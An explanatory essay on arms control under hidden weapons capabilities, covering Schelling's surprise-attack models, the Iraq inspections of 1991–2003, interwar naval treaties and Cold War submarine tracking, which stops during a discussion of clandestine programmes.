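# Arms control and crisis stability when weapons' capabilities are partly hidden

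## What arms control needs rivals to be able to see

Arms control is agreed or reciprocal restraint on weapons, which rival states practise to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The idea took its modern form in the United States around 1960, when strategists were asking how two hostile nuclear powers could avoid a war that neither wanted. The most widely used definition, according to Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that a state's military relation with its potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides have an interest in avoiding an unwanted war, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

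That definition does not call for fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article of the same year, concedes that by some measures armaments might not fall. Disarmament is the older programme of getting rid of weapons, whereas arms control can also mean moving them, protecting them better, or warning a rival before testing them. Arms control does depend on information, because a limit on missiles means little to a government that cannot tell whether its rival has kept to it.

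### What each tool requires a rival to observe

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other would gain by it. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, uses a narrower definition in his chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013): neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. He deliberately excludes first use by a state that is losing a conventional war, because safer missiles and better warning, which reassure a government afraid of surprise attack, would do little to prevent it.

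A crisis is stable in this sense only if each government believes that both sides have a second-strike force, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Counting weapons is not enough to establish that they do. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, points out that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

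Monitoring means collecting information about what a rival is doing, and verification means judging from that information whether the rival is keeping an agreement. Some monitoring, such as visits by inspectors, needs the rival's permission. A state needs neither permission nor access to the rival's territory to use its national technical means, which are its own satellites, listening posts and sensors. Even good pictures do not always show whether the rival is complying. With dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, a government may see a plant clearly and still not know what it is for.

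Schelling proposes two tests of an inspection system: how well it uncovers the truth when somebody is trying to hide it, and how well it lets a truthful state prove what it says. A system can fail one test and pass the other. For example, radar too weak to catch every sneak attack may be good enough to detect bombers that a government wants seen.

A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, lowers the risk of misreading without limiting any weapon. The rival needs to observe very little, perhaps a single launch that matches the notice, though it has to get the message in time and believe it. Reassurance, which is action meant to convince a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it, is harder because the rival can observe behaviour but not intentions. It therefore often rests on costly signals, which are acts that a hostile state would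 be much less willing to take than a peaceful one. Schelling asks how Washington could prove to Moscow, in the middle of a false alarm, that no attack was under way. Saying so would rarely be enough. Washington would have to show where its forces were, and also that it could not exploit their position if Moscow believed it and held back.

### Five things a state can hide

A state may hide a weapon's existence. *Truth or Dare*, a study of nuclear openness and ambiguity (Oliker, Stärk and colleagues, 2023), reports that South Africa developed its nuclear weapons in secret and that Russia concealed its 9M729 cruise missile to avoid blame for the collapse of the treaty that banned ground-launched missiles of that range. Israel is an odd case because its nuclear programme is an open secret.

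Rivals may know that a weapon exists but not how many there are. How much this matters depends on the size of the arsenals, as Schelling shows with some arithmetic. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack to retaliate convincingly, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker has to fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. Against 400 the attacker needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. A treaty that capped each side at 200 would therefore be very hard to monitor, because a handful of hidden missiles would be enough for a disarming strike. Under a cap of 800, a cheat would have to hide more than 1,600 for such a strike.

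Missiles' performance can stay hidden even when every missile is in plain view. In the earlier example of a state with 400 missiles, if the attacker secretly improves its guidance so that each shot succeeds 75 per cent of the time instead of 50, it needs a little over 400 missiles for the same attack instead of 800. A satellite count would not reveal the change.

A state's plans and orders for using a weapon are harder to observe than the weapon itself. In Schelling's example, a government may fully understand how its rival's warning radar works and still have no idea how long the radar's operators would wait to be sure, or what risks they would accept in an emergency.

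Sometimes even the owner does not know how a weapon will perform. In another of Schelling's examples, an armed burglar may have wet ammunition and will not find out until he pulls the trigger. Espionage, inspection and complete honesty cannot reveal what nobody knows. More testing would help, but a state may be able to test where its rival cannot watch.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

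The best-known argument in this field comes from Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. An armed householder goes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to, and either man may fire first because he fears the other will shoot in self-defence.

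Suppose peace is worth 0 to a state, striking first is worth −60, and being struck first is worth −100. If the state waits, and puts the chance of being attacked at *p*, its expected loss is 100*p*. It therefore strikes first if 100*p* is greater than 60, which means *p* is above 0.6.

If there is also an even chance that the rival has a hidden weapon that would raise the loss from being struck first to 140, the expected loss from being struck becomes 120, and the threshold falls to 60/120, or 0.5. A government that put the danger at 0.55 would have waited before but would now strike, even though it has learned nothing new about its rival's intentions and the weapon may not exist.

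Schelling found it surprisingly hard to derive, for players who calculate, a spiral in which the rival notices the lower threshold, grows more afraid, lowers its own, and so on. In his version, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has a fixed, publicly known chance of attacking even when it should not. If that chance is 0.2 on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back, however much each reasons about what the other is thinking. At 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The better choice switches at 0.5, and below that the fears do not compound.

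Rivals' fears of surprise attack do compound if the chance of attack is not fixed, and warning systems can realistically change that chance. For a given budget, a system that misses fewer real attacks will raise more false alarms. A worried government accepts more false alarms, which makes it likelier to attack its rival by accident and gives the rival reason to do the same. Both would gain from an agreement to respond less readily to alarms, but neither could check that the other had kept it, because it would cover how each side makes a future decision. Schelling's advice was to work on things that a rival can observe. A state could visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even pay for a better warning system on the other side.

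Hidden capability can also make striking first less attractive. The payoff of −60 for striking first was based on the strike more or less working. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival has hidden missiles that would survive the strike, and that it would use them to retaliate, bringing the attacker's loss to 100. The expected loss from striking first is then 80, and the threshold rises to 0.8.

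| What the state suspects | Expected loss from striking first | Expected loss from being struck first | Strikes if it puts the danger above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden weapon | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Even chance of a weapon that makes the rival's first strike worse | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |
| Even chance of a force that would survive and retaliate | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Both | 80 | 120 | 0.67 |

Henry Kissinger, whom Krepon quotes on Arms Control Wonk, wanted arms control to create this kind of doubt, to "increase the uncertainty about the possibility of success" in an aggressor's mind. Schelling's model supports this view. If each side's surprise attack has only an even chance of achieving surprise, the limit below which both hold back rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Schelling thought the United States had to look for ways to detect Soviet missile submarines but should hope the problem was insoluble.

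So whether secrecy is dangerous depends on which loss it changes. Oliker and colleagues suggest that ambiguity eases tensions when it leads states to overestimate each other's strength and resolve, and risks escalation when it leads them to underestimate these. That seems right for a government considering aggression, but less convincing for one that fears attack, since overestimating a rival's first-strike weapon lowered the threshold to 0.5.

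### Why governments do not simply tell each other

Rivals often cannot solve this problem by saying what they have, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the standard account of why. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon asks what stops them from finding it.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in a war. Both think the challenger has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it. The challenger then expects 40 from war and the defender expects 20, so both would do better than fighting with any division that gives the challenger between 40 and 80. Now suppose the challenger has a secret weapon and knows that its real chance is 90 per cent. It will not settle for less than 70. The defender still believes the chance is 60 per cent, so it offers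 only 50, and they fight.

The defender has little reason to believe a challenger that says it is stronger than it looks, because a challenger without the weapon would say the same in the hope of a better deal. Fearon's explanation requires both that leaders have private information about their capabilities and willingness to fight and that they have incentives to misrepresent it. Demonstrating the weapon might convince the defender, but some weapons are clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their effect once the rival learns how they work.

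Better information would not remove every danger. Fearon treats commitment problems, where a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it, as a separate cause of war. He links pre-emptive war to the lack of anyone to enforce such deals. His argument about misrepresentation also assumes that some state has the information. A state that does not know how well its own weapon works cannot reveal this to a rival, though it can still bluff about its confidence.

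### When seeing more makes things worse

Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, objects that the many governments and campaigners who treat openness as the cure for wars that concealment might cause rarely ask whether it is. He argues that states without nuclear weapons value transparency mostly as a way to hold the nuclear powers to their disarmament promises, and avoid asking how it affects deterrence for fear of seeming to endorse deterrence. Those effects matter because nuclear weapons will be around for some time, and disclosure that sets off an arms build-up or makes nuclear use more likely is in nobody's interest.

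This could happen if inspectors find a weakness. Schelling recalls that hurricane winds once immobilised a large part of the B-36 bomber fleet, then the main American means of retaliation. Observers on the airfields could have told the Soviet government that it had a few days when much of that fleet could not retaliate, which would have been far more useful than knowing only that such things happen. Revealing the location of missile submarines would create a similar danger at any time. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also help a rival to fight or out-arm the state that reveals it.

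Knowledge can also alarm the side that obtains it. Acton's chapter in Colby and Gerson gives two examples. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961, and this appears to have contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases, and then dispersed aircraft from them, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. These episodes are evidence that accurate information can unsettle a rival, but they are not evidence that disclosure agreements do, because neither began with a policy of openness.

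Schelling makes a strong case for the other side when he discusses President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection. A government that is not planning a surprise attack has every reason to let its rival see that. But it is hard to show this without also revealing where its bombers are stuck on the ground.

No nuclear power has chosen full transparency, as Oliker and colleagues note, and governments are selective about what they disclose. New START, the U.S.–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear arms that expired in February 2026, required each side to give the other detailed information about the numbers, types and deployment of the weapons it covered. It did not require them to declare their shorter-range nuclear weapons or their military stocks of fissile material, which a rival could have used to estimate how many more warheads they could build.

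## Iraq, 1991–2003: when inspection threatens the inspected state

After a U.S.-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq lost, at least on paper, the freedom that nuclear powers have to choose what to disclose. That April, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to verify the end of the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear one. The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq, as the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, points out, and it linked the lifting of economic sanctions to disarmament.

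In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to eliminate weapons that Iraq no longer had. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the war to a failure to reach an arms control deal. Both governments would have been better off if Iraq had verifiably disarmed and the United States had lifted sanctions and left Iraq alone in return. They attribute the failure to the transparency–security trade-off, because inspections thorough enough to convince the United States would also have helped it overthrow Saddam Hussein.

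### Disarming without proof

After the Gulf War, Saddam first wanted to restart uranium enrichment. The threat of another attack changed his mind, and in 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved the destruction. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, traces the decision to his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew. The leadership expected the inspections to end quickly and feared that any new admission would give the United States a pretext to attack.

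But the inspectors kept finding evidence, and Iraqi officials admitted to a planned centrifuge plant and a nuclear weapons research site only when faced with it. At one centrifuge laboratory they stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica that had no traces of enriched uranium. In August 1995, Kamil defected to Jordan. The government did not know how much he would reveal, so it decided to release almost everything. Officials packed boxes of documents into a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA concluded years later that this was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face.

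At the time it had the opposite effect. The disclosures showed that Iraq had done far more to turn biological agents into weapons than the UN had suspected, which made Iraq look like an accomplished liar. According to a later CIA review excerpted in Time, Iraq's habit of cheating and then retreating when caught made its new statements hard to accept. The review also criticized the agency's own analysts for not looking at events through an "Iraqi prism", according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that got the review declassified.

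UNSCOM responded to the disclosures by investigating how Iraq had hidden so much. This led its inspectors towards the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. He lived in palaces large enough to hide serious weapons work. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces or other sites tied to Saddam's security, and in the recordings officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

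Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might simply be protecting itself. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In October 2002 the U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons, and probably had chemical weapons, perhaps as much as 500 tonnes. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a U.S. presidential commission's 2005 report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, calls these assessments "all wrong". When inspectors returned in November 2002, Iraqi officials were almost frantic to help but had very little left to show them. The invasion began in March 2003.

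### What a deal has to satisfy

Coe and Vaynman's model has two players, a monitor (here the United States) and a state that might arm (Iraq), who bargain over disputed issues worth 1 in every period. The monitor moves first. It can offer a division of the issues or start a costly conflict, which could be anything from invasion to sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it refuses the offer, there is a conflict. If it accepts, it then chooses whether to spend money on arming, which may or may not succeed in that period. At the start of the next period, the monitor receives some information about this choice, and the bargaining resumes.

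If the state opens up to inspection, the monitor is more likely to discover a secret effort to arm. It may also learn where the leader sleeps or how badly equipped the army is, which would improve its chances in a conflict with that state.

Suppose the state stays closed, so that the monitor has only its spies and national technical means. Under a deal, the monitor makes generous offers for as long as it sees no arming, and reverts to whatever would have happened without a deal if it does see some. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal can hold if and only if

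δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a gain in the next period is worth, relative to the same gain now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's arming effort succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one period's effort | 0.05 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded | 0.2 without inspections |
| W | Value of conflict to the arming state once it has armed | 7 |
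| V | What that state gets if the monitor catches it and the deal collapses | 2 |
| S | Surplus: how much more the two sides have between them under the deal than if it collapses | 1 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of becoming stronger times the value of the extra strength, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what a cheating state stands to lose. It loses its share of the surplus if the arming succeeds, because everyone then sees it, or if the arming fails and the monitor detects the attempt. S appears in full because the monitor can offer at most the whole surplus as a reward for compliance.

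So the more a state would gain by cheating, the better the monitoring has to be. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a state that already knows how to build nuclear weapons needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred than under a limit of zero. Schelling's arithmetic about hidden missiles suggested a similar conclusion.

If the monitor's own sources are not good enough, inspections can raise τ. The same inequality then has to hold at the higher τ, but V and S may change too. Inspections may have taught the monitor so much that it would rather fight than go back to having no deal. In that case it will punish cheating by attacking while the other state is still open, and V becomes what that state would get from a conflict on those terms. A deal with inspections also has to satisfy

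1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here M is the value of conflict to the monitor when the other state is open, and C is what the other state can expect if it is closed and has no deal. The right-hand side, 1/(1 − δ), is the value of the disputed issues over all periods. The condition compares this with the total that the two sides could get by walking out. The monitor can wait a period for the inspectors to learn what they can and then attack, which is worth δM. The inspected state can expel the inspectors and start arming, which costs k now and brings W next period if it works or C if it does not. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two sides have already divided. If the total exceeds 1/(1 − δ), no division of the issues can keep both of them in the deal.

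Coe and Vaynman use "transparency requirement" for the condition about cheating and "security requirement" for the condition about walking out. The transparency requirement sets a minimum for τ, and the security requirement sets a maximum because M rises as inspectors see more. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

### A worked illustration

The table uses invented numbers to show how the conditions work, not estimates for Iraq. With δ at 0.9, the disputed issues are worth 10 in total. Before any arming, conflict is worth 7 to the monitor and 2 to the other state, so fighting destroys a surplus of 1 that a deal can save. Without a deal, the monitor would choose conflict, because tolerating the arming would be worth only about 6.7 to it. V and C are therefore both 2.

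Arming would raise the other state's conflict value from 2 to 7. One period's effort has a 10 per cent chance of producing that gain of 5, so its expected value after discounting is 0.45, or 0.40 net of the effort. If the probability of unaided detection is 0.2, the expected loss from cheating is only about 0.25, so the state would cheat. The probability of detection would have to reach about 0.38 to deter it.

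If inspectors could detect cheating with probability 0.38 without learning anything else, a deal would be possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that without a trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting other secrets, a deal is always possible and never requires perfect detection, however tempting cheating may be.

Now suppose that raising detection to τ also shifts 2(τ − 0.2) of conflict value from the inspected state to the monitor. Expelling the inspectors and arming would be worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2) − 0.05, or 2.2, to the inspected state. The security requirement becomes 1 + 0.9M + 2.2 ≤ 10, so M can be at most about 7.56. Inspections can therefore add no more than about 0.56 to the monitor's conflict value, which limits τ to about 0.48. The minimum τ also rises, from 0.38 to about 0.43, because a monitor that would do better in a conflict must get more from the deal, which leaves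 the inspected state with less to lose by cheating.

| Conflict value that openness shifts to the monitor | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection that is still safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | No limit | Deal possible |
| 2(τ − 0.2) | 0.43 | 0.48 | Deal possible within a narrow range |
| 3(τ − 0.2) | 0.47 | 0.39 | No deal |

The range disappears when the multiplier reaches about 2.3, so a modest increase in accidental disclosure can make a workable deal impossible. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and inspect. A severe trade-off for just one of them is enough to rule out a deal.

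Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as a case like the one in the table's bottom row. Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon before 1991 and still had the scientists, so cheating was tempting. Because it had a record of concealment, intelligence gathered from outside the country would not be enough, and thorough inspections would have exposed Saddam to people who were trying to kill him. In principle, a neutral inspectorate avoids this problem by telling the monitoring state only whether the inspected state is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but American intelligence infiltrated it.

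### Was unobserved arming enough to cause the war?

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain preventive war using only the possibility of hidden arming. If a state's investment in weapons is perfectly visible, its rival can deter the investment by threatening to attack, and peace holds. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to build the weapon in secret and present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

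In a blog post about Iraq, Debs and Monteiro add that the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing of the invasion. The attacks made even a small chance of an Iraqi bomb seem intolerable and undermined the Bush administration's trust that its intelligence agencies would detect threats in time. The theory also offers a reason why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. A war with North Korea would have been far more damaging, and a North Korean bomb would have changed less because the United States already had few options against the country.

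Coe and Vaynman agree that the problem was uncertainty about arming, but ask why inspections did not remove it. Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors could not prove a negative. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors watching every possible site could have satisfied Washington, and that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did so at modest cost during an insurgency. This example is weaker than they suggest, because the Survey Group could go where it liked only after Saddam's government had fallen. Its success does not show that inspectors could have reached the same certainty while he was in power.

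Debs and Monteiro also explain better than Coe and Vaynman how a war could be fought over weapons that did not exist. Their account implies that such wars will sometimes happen. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state without a deal will arm, and in their model everyone knows that it will, so the monitor fights to stop real arming. Iraq had no deal but had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once the sanctions were gone. The trade-off is more useful for explaining why the mistake about Iraq's weapons was so hard to correct.

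Washington thought Iraq's obstruction revealed a great deal about its weapons, which does not fit the model either. Coe and Vaynman show in the appendix that, without a deal, a state stays closed only because openness would weaken it in a conflict, and not to conceal its arming, which everyone already expects. A monitor that understood this would learn nothing about weapons from being denied access to a palace.

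A popular alternative explanation is that Saddam was bluffing to make Iran, Israel and his enemies at home believe he still had the weapons. Debs and Monteiro allow that this may have played a part. Coe and Vaynman reject it, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence for it in the captured records. It does describe officials who feared that admitting past programmes would bring more punishment.

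### Warships and aircraft between the wars

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are in one way a better test, because the same governments were negotiating over several kinds of weapon. The Washington and London treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships but did not provide for inspection. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship. Spies could not detect that a ship was slightly over its permitted tonnage, but nobody thought that mattered much. The limits restrained competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

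The same powers could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon be making bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspection could have helped, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after the First World War and even the French admitted this had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The United States worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn of its defences in the Philippines.

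This is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument, since the powers limited the weapons they could watch from outside and failed to limit those that needed inspectors. (Coe and Vaynman explain the Cold War's SALT and INF missile agreements in the same way.) But the British case includes a risk that their two-player model leaves out, which is that openness can alarm an ally. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that the French would see how little Britain had and conclude that the promise was worthless.

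Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their Iraqi, interwar and Cold War cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not show how much of the spending a milder trade-off would have prevented.

### False alarms, hidden weapons and domestic politics

In the model, monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, though a high rate makes deals harder to sustain because a state might be punished despite complying. If every alarm ended the deal, even with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each period, a faithfully kept deal would last only 20 periods on average.

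False alarms did a lot of damage in Iraq. The presidential commission's *Case Study* describes how most U.S. agencies decided that some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. Nearly all the agencies' information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts also came to demand evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, and took contrary information as a sign of clever concealment.

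More detection is not much use to a monitor who is unwilling to believe a clean result. But inspectors who can enter a factory may clear up a false suspicion as well as find a real violation. The model leaves out this benefit, so it may understate the value of inspections.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone learns at once when a state succeeds in arming, because the newly armed state will want to use its strength in bargaining. But Iraq had biological warheads for its missiles in 1990, and the UN did not find out until Kamil defected in 1995, after Iraq had destroyed its stocks. A state has even more reason to hide a clandestine capability, because disclosure would make it less effective. If a state can hide a finished weapon and choose when to reveal it, monitoring has to be at least as good as the model implies, and probably better.

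For Iraq, the most doubtful assumption seems to be that domestic politics is secondary. Coe and Vaynman argue that Americans disagreed about how much verification was adequate only because intrusive inspection was dangerous. If it had been harmless, they say in the appendix, the two superpowers could have adopted whatever level of inspection the most sceptical side or faction wanted. That is a reasonable explanation of disputes about inspection, but it does not cover disputes about what the inspected state should get in return.

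*Sanctions with Inspectors* makes a strong case that the main obstacle to a deal for much of the 1990s was that Iraq could not expect compliance to end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In March 1997 the U.S. secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said publicly that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official policy. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM, later said that politics would have prevented American leaders from lifting the sanctions. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor rewards compliance because it also gains from the deal. If the monitor cannot deliver the reward, or wants the other government removed even if it complies, no value of τ will produce a deal.

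The two explanations overlap, because the American wish to remove Saddam made inspections dangerous and sanctions relief unlikely. The trade-off better explains where Iraq obstructed the inspectors, while the missing reward better explains why it stopped cooperating with them altogether in 1998. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off Iraq could have proved its compliance and avoided the war. But by 2002 neither the trade-off nor the missing reward may have mattered much. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds that President Bush had probably decided to invade months before the inspectors returned, and that nothing Saddam did by then would have prevented the invasion.

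## Submarine tracking and stealth: capabilities that lose value once revealed

Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of his palaces partly because they might learn how to attack him. The United States had a different reason for secrecy during the Cold War. Its navy had learned to follow Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders feared losing this ability if the Soviets found out.

The political scientists Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use submarine tracking as an example of a clandestine capability. A new tank still works after the enemy has heard about it, but a method of finding submarines by their noise may not, because the enemy can build quieter submarines. If the owner keeps the method secret, it cannot deter anyone. Fearon's argument suggests that the enemy has little reason to believe a mere claim. Proof may show the enemy how to make its submarines harder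 to track, in which case the owner loses both the military advantage and the deterrent.

### Following Soviet submarines

The first Soviet missile submarines had to sail far from home to bring American targets within range. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, describes how the U.S. Navy took advantage of this. SOSUS, a network of seabed microphones, picked up the low, steady tones of Soviet machinery and propellers from very far away. By 1974 it had 22 installations, along the American coasts and near narrow passages on the submarines' routes. Patrol aircraft or an American attack submarine used SOSUS detections to decide where to start looking. The attack submarine then followed its target from behind, where the target's sonar was weakest, sometimes for the whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again.

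The U.S. Navy wanted to be able to sink Soviet missile submarines before they fired. According to Cote, both sides seem to have assumed that any still in port when war began would never get close enough to hit the United States.

This advantage depended on Soviet submarines staying noisy. In 1965 Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the Navy, said there were "no secrets or no real magic in the technology" that had made American submarines so much quieter than Soviet ones. American engineers had spent years checking how each piece of machinery was mounted and how its noise escaped into the water, and Soviet engineers could do the same.

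The Navy therefore hid how well it could listen. Crews following up a SOSUS detection of a Soviet submarine used only passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. They often practised on friendly or neutral vessels, including diesel trawlers. Intelligence officials were reluctant to share SOSUS data even with the forces that hunted submarines, which made the system less useful to those forces.

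### The spy ring and the Soviet response

John Walker, a U.S. Navy warrant officer, began spying for the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. The Washington Post's *Spy Tip Followed Tarot Cards* (1985) reported that the FBI caught him and several associates only in 1985, after a tip from his former wife. According to Cote, the Soviets learned from Walker's ring how vulnerable their missile submarines were. Green and Long write that the exposure confirmed American fears about countermeasures, and that the United States took years to recover some of its tracking capability.

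The Soviets could change where their submarines patrolled sooner than they could make them quiet. In 1973 they deployed the first Delta-class submarine, whose missiles had a range of about 4,000 miles. It could reach American targets from Arctic waters near home, without crossing the SOSUS barriers, and the rest of the Soviet navy could protect it there. Western analysts called these protected areas bastions.

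The Soviet Union took much longer to build quieter submarines. American specialists had predicted that the Delta would be quiet, and they lost credibility when it wasn't. The Victor III attack submarine of 1978 was the first Soviet design quiet enough to please the Soviets. By the mid-1980s the Akula class was nearly as quiet as American submarines and could elude SOSUS. The U.S. Navy responded with new sensors and closer cooperation between ships, aircraft and submarines. Cote judges that the recovery was only partial and did not come close to restoring the advantage the Navy had enjoyed in the 1960s and 1970s.

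It is unclear how much of this was Walker's doing. The Soviets had probably started work on the Delta's missile before his information could have influenced them. Dismukes (2020), in *The Return of Great-Power Competition*, adds that they knew about the American advantage in quietness from everyday operations as well as from spies. They could also learn from newspapers. The Center for Naval Analyses, in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986), concluded that official American statements would have led any reasonable analyst to expect attacks on Soviet missile submarines. The spies could add evidence of how well the tracking worked.

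The United States was slow to recognize that the Soviets had adapted, and for most of a decade it protected a secret they had already acted on. Dismukes, who directed a group that advised naval intelligence, recalls that analysts reading Soviet military writings had described the bastions since 1973. The Navy did not accept this until a secret intelligence breakthrough in 1980–81. (Cote attributes the discovery to the Navy breaking the Walker ring in 1981, which is hard to reconcile with the arrests in 1985.)

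### When it pays to reveal

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states in a long peacetime competition can have good reason to reveal clandestine capabilities, because looking strong can bring political gains for years. Many scholars had assumed that states have little reason to do so. Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability if it could find another way to do the same job (low "uniqueness") and its rival would struggle to develop countermeasures (low "responsiveness").

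A simple inequality shows how the variables work together. Revealing is worthwhile if

G > p × A × c × (1 − r)

Here G is the political gain from revealing the capability, p is the chance of war, A is its value in a war, c is the chance that the rival counters it after disclosure, and r is the share of the lost advantage that the owner could replace by other means.

Suppose G is 3, A is 100 and the chance of war is 10 per cent. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of countering the capability once it is revealed and the owner has no substitute, the expected loss from revealing it is 8. This exceeds G, so the owner should keep it secret. If a substitute could replace three quarters of the advantage, the loss falls to 2 and revealing the capability is better. The loss is also 2 if the owner has no substitute but the rival has only a 20 per cent chance of countering the capability.

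*Conceal or Reveal?* argues that the history of American submarine tracking confirms the theory. The secrecy of the 1960s certainly fits, since SOSUS and the attack submarines detected Soviet submarines by noise that the Soviets could reduce. In the 1980s the United States became much more open. At least three times, the Navy sent its entire attack submarine force to sea within days, partly to influence Soviet leaders' beliefs about the force. In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, publicly announced a strategy of attacking the bastions in a conventional war, to gain leverage before the war turned nuclear.

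These displays showed how fast American submarines could reach the bastions, but not how they would find their targets. Most unclassified studies expressed doubt that they could find enough of the Soviet missile submarines. The Soviets still behaved as if the threat was real. According to Cote, they concentrated on protecting their missile submarines instead of attacking Western shipping. But they had begun doing this before the American displays, so the displays don't fully explain it.

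A simpler explanation for the new openness is that the Navy had less to lose by talking about the threat, because it knew by 1981 that the Soviets had moved their submarines to safer waters. This fits Green and Long's reasoning about what a state loses by revealing a capability, but it makes the 1980s weaker evidence that uniqueness and responsiveness drove the decision.

### Radio intercepts and stealth aircraft

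Green and Long give three shorter examples, which rest partly on allegations. The first is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt the systems that Soviet commanders used to control their forces, including nuclear ones. The evidence comes from East German intelligence sources. Green and Long think the United States kept the programme secret because it was valuable and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. The Soviets may have fixed them for their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

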